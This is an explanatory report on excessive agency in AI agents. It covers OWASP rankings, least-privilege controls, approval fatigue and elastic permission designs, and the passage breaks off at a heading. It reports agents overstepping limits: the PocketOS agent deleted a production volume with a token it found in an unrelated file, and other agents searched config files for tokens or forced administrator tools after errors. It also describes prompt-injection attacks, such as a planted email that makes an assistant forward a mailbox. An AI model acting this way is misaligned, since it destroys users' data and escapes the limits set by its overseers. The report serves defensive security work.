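# Can security guidance, procurement, insurance and liability make narrow AI agent permissions the default?

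## What is excessive agency, and what would narrow permissions by default look like?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. Some agents write and run code, while others sort mail, update records or fill in web forms. An agent has excessive agency when it has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The term comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks for developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 ranking of language-model risks. An agent with narrow permissions has only the tools, access and freedom to act that its task needs.

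### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text, and other software turns that text into actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads mail, runs a command or makes a payment. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file.

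To handle such a request, the program around the model first gives it a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a short structured message containing the name of the email search tool and the search terms. The program, which is ordinary code, reads the message, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then writes a call to fetch a particular email, and later a call to write the file. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user instead of another call.

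The mail server runs its own check. Each request includes a credential, often a token (a long string of characters used like a password), and the server looks up what that credential allows. A permission is what a tool or credential lets the agent do in another system, such as read, write or delete data. The server doesn't receive the user's original instruction or whatever led the model to make the call, so if the credential is valid for the action, a mistaken request goes through just as an intended one would.

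### Three causes, and a mailbox that shows all of them

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the problem as a vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. The definition applies equally whether a model invents a fact, misreads a vague request or follows an attacker's text, because the damage depends on what the surrounding system lets the output do. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes.

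Excessive functionality means that an agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might pick a ready-made connector that can also modify and delete them. Open-ended tools, such as a shell (a text interface for running commands of any kind), are a severe case. An agent given a shell just to write its output to a file can also run every other command. OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files.

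Excessive permissions arise when a tool has more access than it needs to the system it connects to. A shopping assistant that recommends products needs to read one table of a database. If it logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records, that login grants too much access, even if the tool itself appears limited. The same problem occurs when a tool meant to serve one user connects through a privileged account that can open every user's files.

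Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents as soon as the model calls for it.

An example from OWASP contains all three. A personal assistant has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. It only needs to read mail, but the connector the developer chose can also send it. An attacker sends an email with instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. When the assistant reads the email to summarise it, the model treats the planted text as an instruction and sends the private mail from the victim's own account.

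A different fix removes each cause:

- **Functionality:** the developer uses a connector that can only read mail, so the model has no sending function to call.
- **Permissions:** the assistant logs in through OAuth, a standard by which a user grants a program limited access to an account, and the grant covers reading only. The model can still call the sending function, but the mail service refuses the request.
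- **Autonomy:** the assistant may draft messages, but the user has to review each one and press "send".

The first two fixes work whatever the model writes, but the third depends on a person noticing a problem in the draft. All three can stop the planted email from causing a leak of the inbox, but the model still reads that email and might produce a false summary. OWASP also mentions limiting how fast the assistant can send, which it classes as a way to reduce damage, since the first few messages would still go out.

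Whether a permission is excessive depends on the task. The programmer and writer Martin Fowler (2026) reports in *Agentic Email* hearing of people whose agents read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own. Such an agent needs permission to send, so a read-only connector would defeat its purpose. The user could still limit its autonomy by requiring approval for every reply, or limit whom it can email, for instance to people the user already corresponds with.

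### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

These fixes rest on the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. OWASP has since extended it to "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting agents only the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks. The extension is needed because an agent can do harm while staying within its access rights if it uses them at the wrong moment and nobody is there to stop it.

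In prompt injection, the attack in the mailbox example, someone plants text that makes an agent reading it follow their instructions. Training a model to ignore such text helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it can be enough. First, agents have to follow some instructions in what they read, such as a tool's documentation, which is meant to change how the agent behaves. Second, a model refuses only with some probability. If a guard correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can try many times to find the other 1%. A credential that lacks the right to send mail can't be used to send it, however many times an attacker tries.

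A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the mailbox case, the attacker uses the assistant to get into an inbox he cannot open himself. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives a version with two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that was supposed to have little authority. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request that causes it to make a private project public or delete it. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, also points to EchoLeak, a real exploit in which Microsoft's Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking anything.

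### The PocketOS deletion

Excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live data on 24 April 2026.

The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and Railway stored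 the volume's backups in the same volume. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane wrote his account, the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but some later accounts leave that out. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes deleted "databases" and lost backups, though Crane describes one database. The article doubts that a cyber policy written with intruders in mind would pay for such a loss. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look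 unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

The two accounts disagree about the token, though less than they seem to. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, says that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that a token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project down to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave more access than the work required. The scopes he lists limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted limits on which operations it permits. A token for one project's production environment would have been narrower, but on that description it could probably still have deleted the production volume while its owner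 believed that it managed domains.

All three of OWASP's causes are present. The agent could run arbitrary commands, which is the kind of open-ended functionality OWASP warns about, though it is hard to avoid in a coding tool. The token carried permissions far beyond its purpose. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without confirmation. The case fits the usual description less well in one respect, because PocketOS never assigned that token to the agent. The agent could read files on a developer's machine, so it effectively held every credential stored in them. An inventory of the tools and logins deliberately given to the agent would have missed this token.

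Written rules were in force, and they did not help. Asked for an explanation, the agent produced a text that listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. It is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such a text after the event in the same way as any other answer. The request and the token's scope are firmer ground. The main rule in that text, moreover, forbids destructive commands in git, the program that developers use to track versions of code, and the deletion went through a web request. Crane's own conclusion is sound: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a builder gives the model.)

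### Where a default sits

A default is the setting that applies unless someone deliberately changes it. People set an agent's defaults at three points, and an agent with narrow permissions at one point may have broad permissions at the next.

The builder, the firm or person who makes the agent product, sets its defaults, including which tools are on, which files the agent can read and whether it asks before running a command. A mailbox assistant with narrow defaults would have only a reading function and request read-only access, and anyone who wanted it to send mail would have to switch that on. Firms that supply the systems agents connect to also set defaults. Railway changed one of its own after the PocketOS loss. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions made through the programming interface can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made in the user dashboard already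 could. Customers get this protection without doing anything, but it does not narrow any permission, since an account-wide token can still be used to delete a volume.

The deployer, the organisation that connects the agent to its own systems and runs it, makes the second set of choices. It decides which account the agent logs in with, what each token gives access to, and whether the agent runs on a machine where it can find production credentials. A deployer can limit a product with broad permissions by giving it a read-only login. It can also undo a builder's precautions with a single administrator's token, as PocketOS unknowingly did.

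Users set the third default as they work, by approving or refusing actions. An approval can cover one action, a whole session or all similar future actions, and the longer it lasts, the more it becomes the new default. Crane quotes Cursor's advertised guardrails, including human approval for privileged operations, but does not say which approval setting was on when the agent ran the command.

Even a careful developer cannot fix the right permissions for an agent in advance, because they depend on what the user asks it to do. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs at installation because the app does a known set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The narrowest workable permission lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment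 box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Resetting the agent between the two tasks would be safe but would erase what it had learned. Working out the new permission automatically is risky because the agent has by then read pages that an attacker may have written to. They treat this as an open research problem. For now, narrow permissions by default can only mean coarser limits: few tools, logins that match the kind of work, approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a deliberate decision by someone before any of these limits is loosened.

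Four outside levers might bring builders and deployers to that arrangement:

- Security guidance tells them what a careful firm does, and has force to the extent that they, or someone with power over them, adopt it.
- Procurement lets a buyer make narrow permissions a condition of the sale.
- Insurance can reward them through the price and terms of a policy, or leave the losses from broadly empowered agents uncovered.
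- Liability makes a firm pay for harm that narrower permissions would have prevented, which gives it a reason to narrow them beforehand.

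## Why do agents get more permission than they need?

Most excess permission has ordinary causes. Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended task will require, broad access takes less work to set up than narrow access, and people get tired of approving an agent's actions one at a time. Many models add to the problem by using a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Competition between builders also encourages broad access. Security guidance, procurement, insurance or liability can make narrow permissions normal only if it overcomes these causes without too much work being lost or delayed.

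### Open-ended tasks

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If its user logs it in with one of GitHub's "classic" access tokens, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (stored project) the user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. An attacker can exploit the extra access. In 2025 Invariant Labs reported an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

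A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another repository. A user who doesn't want to issue a new token each time will issue one that covers all three tasks, so each task runs with permissions that only the others need.

Agents also add to their tasks as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. This helps a user who didn't know about the second issue, but a permission covering only the first page would have stopped the agent from reading it. Software could try to predict the right permissions from the request, but Parkinson and colleagues note that such predictions can be too narrow or too broad.

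### The work of setting limits

People granted too much access long before there were agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and test code automatically) had more permissions than they needed. People ask for a missing permission because its absence immediately stops their work, but they have little reason to remove an unused one until something goes wrong.

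Ready-made tools make it even easier to give agents broad access. Many agents find and call tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. It also cites research showing that MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, often run with broad access to their host machine. A deployer who installs such a server gets that access by default and has to take extra steps to restrict it.

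Restricting an agent can be a lot of trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) compares the options for users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safe, but users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Turning off all permission checks takes no upkeep but gives no protection.

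Users often give agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules such as one approving anything run with Python. A Python program can run any other command, so in practice the Python rule allows nearly everything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, which is unclear from the post, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

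### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in an August post it gave the figure as 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, as the company acknowledges, so the rate alone does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that they push back when they are able to judge what the agent is proposing.

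A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

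The experiment compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate classifier model decides whether to block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a project's owner would be. That would help explain their low overall figure, but not the drop after many prompts, which would be expected from fatigue.

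Smaller studies by other researchers suggest the same. For *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Thirteen said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, someone asked to approve running a setup script sees a familiar command but authorises whatever the script contains.

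*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether writing rules beforehand, which might avoid approval fatigue, protects users from a simulated agent that goes beyond what they asked for. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of the agent's actions. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model, according to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

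Not all automatic approval comes from fatigue. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have probably stopped checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when needed. The 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed and the 115 they surveyed described similar adjustments, overseeing riskier work more closely and checking less when time was short. Watching works for mistakes that develop slowly, but it would not have helped with a deletion like PocketOS's, which took nine seconds.

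An approval given out of fatigue can also stay in effect after the session ends. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue by silently widening what the system trusts. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that learned its rules from such approvals would keep applying choices the user made out of fatigue.

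Anthropic has responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Whether this narrows an agent's freedom depends on the user. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks bypassed, and the classifier adds a limit for those users. Auto mode also suspends rules as broad as the Python one. Anthropic concedes in the March post that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt. The agent's credentials stay the same in both cases, so the limit depends on the classifier's reliability.

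### Models that choose the stronger tool

Surplus permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated scenarios in fields such as coding, healthcare and education. Each scenario gave the agent a task, up to five turns, and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. The first call to any low-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool would have succeeded. The high-privilege tools worked the first time.

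The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while it still had a low-privilege one to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns an error with an instruction to retry. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team used for case studies and training, instead calls an administrator's tool that forces the entry through without the usual checks, even though it has two other ordinary tools left. Some models overreach mostly after failures like this. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one low-privilege tool and 35 times after trying two.

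Every low-privilege tool failed on first use, so the 30% figure describes how agents respond to obstacles and probably overstates how often they overreach when everything works. But obstacles are common in practice, and Anthropic has recorded similar behaviour among its own staff's agents. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Such a search can leave an agent with more permission than anyone decided to give it. In a later case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

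Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A model that has learned to refuse malicious requests can still choose an administrator's tool it doesn't need when the request is harmless.

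They then tried instructing the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and retry before moving to a stronger one. This reduced overreach, but less so once the low-privilege tools started to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. The team trained models first on worked examples of careful tool choice, then in simulation. A model earned a reward of 1 for finishing with only low-privilege tools and lost a point for using a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones. Qwen3-8B's overreach rate fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. Two smaller models ended at 39.71% and 18.93%.

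The training scenarios did not overlap with the test scenarios, but they followed the same design, including the error on first use. The models may partly have learned that a second attempt works, which is not always true in real systems. Even so, the best of the three overreached in nearly a fifth of scenarios, so a deployer could not rely on such training instead of removing the stronger tools.

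### What narrowing costs

In experiments on artificial tasks, limits can interfere very little with an agent's work. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks with and without prompt injection. Its designs tie each approval to a particular effect, so that consent to one action does not cover another. They allowed agents to complete all 97 harmless tasks without a false block, and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. The approvers were simulated, so they did not keep the agent waiting as a busy person might. The low number of approval requests also depends on what the policy leaves unrestricted. When it set no limit on total payments, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time.

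Another approach is to hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that reveals a tool for sending mail only when the task requires it and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Iyer and Babu check for excessive blocking by measuring how many tasks fail because a tool the agent legitimately needed never appeared. They report that the system eliminated unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools in their benchmark without reducing completion of tasks that required authorisation. The protection fails if an attacker's text can forge the confirmation. Someone also has to label every tool's risks and requirements beforehand, and this kind of setup work leads deployers to grant broad access instead.

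Anthropic's figures for auto mode show a sharper trade-off in real use. Its classifier uses a quick filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower check to reconsider only those. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 6.6% and 17% figures are rough because they come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a wrongful block, the agent usually needs one retry, because it receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

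Cursor, whose coding agent has a similar automatic review, says that about 7% of chats in that mode involve at least one interruption, and that some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The first figure counts chats and the second counts actions, so they don't show how much the review reduced interruptions. But blocking 40% of actions would make an agent hard to use, and people then look for ways to turn the limits off. Anthropic says that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were moving towards bypassing checks entirely.

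The same post says that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the developers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a code project). The comparison doesn't show that fewer interruptions caused the difference, since those developers may have been more productive already. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality. But if interruptions do account for most of the difference, approving every step slows developers substantially, and a builder whose agent asks less often has a selling point.

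Some restrictions also require a different kind of agent. In CaMeL, a design that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, the agent first writes its plan as a program, which other software can then check against the user's goal. This assumes that each tool has a clear meaning, such as "send this message". An agent that uses a website through clicks and keystrokes has no such tools, and a rule about clicks would not distinguish a harmless click from one that makes a payment.

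These experiments show that an agent can still complete a defined task under a well-designed limit. But none of them compared the same real work done with broad and with narrow credentials, so they don't show how much an organisation would lose by narrowing access for everything its agents do.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a way to avoid fixing permissions in advance. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can get more during a task, but larger or riskier additions are harder to get. The owner sets an outer boundary, called the envelope, and the organisation's security staff set a ceiling of actions and combinations of actions that the agent may never have. A separate program, the issuer, grants credentials within these limits. The language model can request more authority from the issuer but cannot override it.

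Each addition is a lease that expires. In the paper's example, the agent can keep permission to read for up to 60 minutes but permission to write for only 20. While it holds extra authority, it spends from a budget that slowly refills, and the cost per minute depends on three things:

- **Power:** reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9.
- **Closeness to a forbidden combination:** the main one joins untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending information out or changing something elsewhere. The cost multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the session has already touched. With one of the three elements the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third outright.
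- **Repetition:** each recent request makes the next one more expensive, and this effect fades with time.

Before it chooses a tool, the agent sees how much of its budget each permission would use, and it can return permissions it no longer needs so that they stop drawing on the budget. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline. If a request is within the limits but the budget can't cover it, the request goes to the owner.

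In a simulation, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It starts with permission to read the code, which costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it finds the fault and adds permission to write, raising the total cost to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it finishes and returns both permissions, having spent 93 units. Taking both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long.

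In a second simulation, an instruction planted in a public issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute, and the total charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. It doesn't have enough units left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to summarise issues, which is much easier to recognise as a problem than 22 separate prompts. The agent still reads eight private repositories, but the ceiling prevents the leak because a session that has read both untrusted text and private data can't publish anything, even after it has given up access to the data.

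The paper presents its simulation, which uses numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, as an example and not as an empirical result. It leaves open whether a model would respond to the costs at all. A model might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. The guarantees also hold only if every credential the agent can use passes through the issuer, so they would not cover a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS. Since private data can leak in seconds, even a short lease may be too long for an action that nobody can undo.

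### Which tasks need broad authority

The case against narrow limits is that people want an agent to take a loosely described goal and work out how to reach it, and narrow limits prevent that. This argument is strongest when nobody can predict the steps a task will need, such as tracing a fault through several systems, or when a long job runs unattended. Anthropic says that Nuro, one of its customers, runs research agents overnight that return finished code for review by morning. An agent that stopped for approval during the night would sit idle until someone was available to respond.

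Many tasks need very little authority, though the evidence for this is indirect. The cloud accounts that used 1% of their permissions suggest a large surplus, but most of them were not agents. The scenarios of Yang and colleagues cannot show how common such tasks are, because the researchers made sure that low-privilege tools would suffice in all of them. For many jobs, however, the description makes it clear that little authority is needed. Summarising mail, looking up an order or enrolling a student involves known systems and a known result. Even a large job can need only narrow permissions. Adobe uses an agent to keep pricing and promotional pages accurate across more than 90 countries, and its engineers receive the finished changes for review. An agent doing this needs to read the pages and propose changes, but not to publish them.

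Some of the tasks where broad authority is most useful are also those where models most often use more privilege than they need. Infrastructure work, such as finding out why a cloud service keeps failing, produced some of the highest rates of over-privileged tool use in Yang and colleagues' study, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. An agent doing this work may need to read logs and settings across many systems, but it rarely needs to change all of those systems at once. Its owner can give it broad read access, then temporary permission to change one system once it has found the fault.

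It also helps if someone can undo what the agent does. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the user's project without a classifier check, because developers can review and reverse those edits with version control. An agent can therefore have considerable freedom inside a project and strict limits outside it.

A few tasks inherently require a dangerous combination of permissions. An agent that moves private code into a public repository must read private data and write to a public place. If it has also read untrusted text, it has all three elements that elastic least privilege forbids together. Parkinson and colleagues would require the owner to approve that particular use, or a trusted process to clean the material before a separate session publishes it.

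## What do OWASP and government guidance ask for, and whom do they bind?

OWASP, six government cyber agencies and the 2026 Singapore Consensus all advise builders and deployers to limit what an agent can access. None of them can make anyone comply. Their advice gains force when a buyer, an auditor, a regulator or a court adopts it, and adoption is easier if the advice is precise and fits how people use agents.

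### From eighth place to third

OWASP ranked excessive agency eighth in its first list of ten language-model risks in 2023, sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the August 2026 edition. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, gives one explanation. He says most applications were chat windows or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with lasting memory, file access and the ability to carry out long tasks had become normal.

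Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) overstates the rise by calling it the biggest climb on the list. The rise was three places, and the ranking printed in the same article shows that Unbounded Consumption, the risk that an attacker or a looping agent runs up huge computing costs, climbed four, from tenth to sixth. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the rise correctly.

A ranking also shows only the order of risks, so third place does not show how much harm excessive agency causes or whether the harm per agent is growing. Excessive agency overtook supply chain attacks, poisoned training data and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software unchecked). Improper output handling fell to tenth place, but Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, warns that it is no safer than before and fell because everything above it became more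 urgent.

OWASP's view of what can be fixed has changed more than the ranking shows. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, an old attack where someone types database commands into a form on a website. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. They can't do the same with a language model, because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Wilson now regards prompt injection as unavoidable, and the 2026 edition tells developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks." If nobody can make the model reliable, developers mainly have to rely on controlling its permissions.

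### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. In the final ranking, OWASP weighted the experts' votes at three-quarters and the incidents at one quarter.

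According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders said they chose this split because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because one noisy year of data could otherwise overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. With a quarter of the weight, incident data can change a risk's rank when it differs widely from the votes, but it can't reorder the whole list.

The votes and the incident data differed widely on two risks. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but recorded incidents could also be rare because experts overrate the risk, and a count of incidents can't show which explanation is right. Voters ranked misinformation, where a model's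 false output leads to a bad decision or action, near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents.

Expert votes and incident records broadly agreed on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that it is the risk where expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti says the same, but also says that sensitive information disclosure is the only entry where votes and incidents fully agree, a view Citadelo attributes to OWASP. Both statements can be true only if the two placings for excessive agency were close but not identical. None of these accounts gives the placings.

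Readers also can't work out excessive agency's ranks in the vote and the incident data from the published weights. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident data, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both, its average would be 2, which would have put it first overall. Prompt injection still came first, so OWASP probably weighted some kind of score instead of ranks. In that case, several different pairs of ranks could have put excessive agency third.

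The agreement between votes and incidents is more informative than the exact placings would be, because where the two agree, the result depends little on how OWASP weighted them. The high rank of excessive agency is therefore better supported than that of prompt injection. The rank doesn't measure risk per agent, because the databases record only what people noticed and reported, and nobody has counted the agents that ran without incident. Much of the commentary welcoming the result comes from companies that sell agent security.

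### The controls, from strongest to weakest

OWASP lists its recommended controls without ranking them. They can be ordered by how much each one depends on how a model or a person later behaves.

The strongest restriction is to remove a tool altogether. OWASP gives the example of a tool that a team tried during development and replaced with a better one but never disconnected, so the agent can still call it. Removing it wouldn't disrupt any work, since nobody uses it, and no output from the model could restore it.

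The next step is to narrow what the remaining tools can do, which depends on each tool's code working properly. A tool meant to run one particular shell command can let the model run others if it fails to filter its input. The 2025 text says to avoid open-ended tools "where possible", which still allows coding agents. Citadelo's summary of the 2026 edition says to avoid them altogether, which would exclude most coding agents now in use.

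The third control is to narrow the credentials, so that the receiving system refuses requests outside the agent's job even if a tool is badly written. OWASP adds that an agent working for a particular user should act with only those of the user's rights that the task requires. Citadelo's shorter rule is that an agent should never be able to do more than the person asking. This stops an ordinary employee from using an agent to open a colleague's files, but it does little when the person asking is an administrator, because most tasks need far less access than an administrator has.

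Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions is weaker, because it works only if the person notices the problem. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a plainly dangerous command. OWASP says to put the approval step in the tool itself or in the system that receives the request. In its example, a tool that publishes social media posts contains its own approval routine. This prevents the model from skipping the step, which it might do if the only safeguard were an instruction to ask first.

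OWASP also tells developers to have the receiving system check authorisation for every request, instead of letting the model decide what it may do. This principle is known as complete mediation. The check can only enforce limits that somebody has already set. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the token's permissions had been narrower or a separate policy had restricted deletions.

OWASP says two further measures can limit damage but do not prevent excessive agency. Logs and monitoring let someone discover unwanted actions, and rate limits slow those actions, leaving more time to discover them. Both help when harm builds up gradually, as when an agent forwards a mailbox one message at a time. The PocketOS deletion was a single request, so almost any rate limit would have allowed it, and a log would have recorded it after the data was gone.

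These controls changed little in 2026, according to Citadelo, although the document grew from 46 pages to 122. That stability helps anyone who wants to write them into a contract, but the wording is less helpful. OWASP repeatedly asks for the "minimum necessary", and two competent engineers could disagree about what that is for an agent with an open-ended job. Requiring a mail-summarising agent to log in with read-only access leaves much less room for disagreement.

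### Least agency

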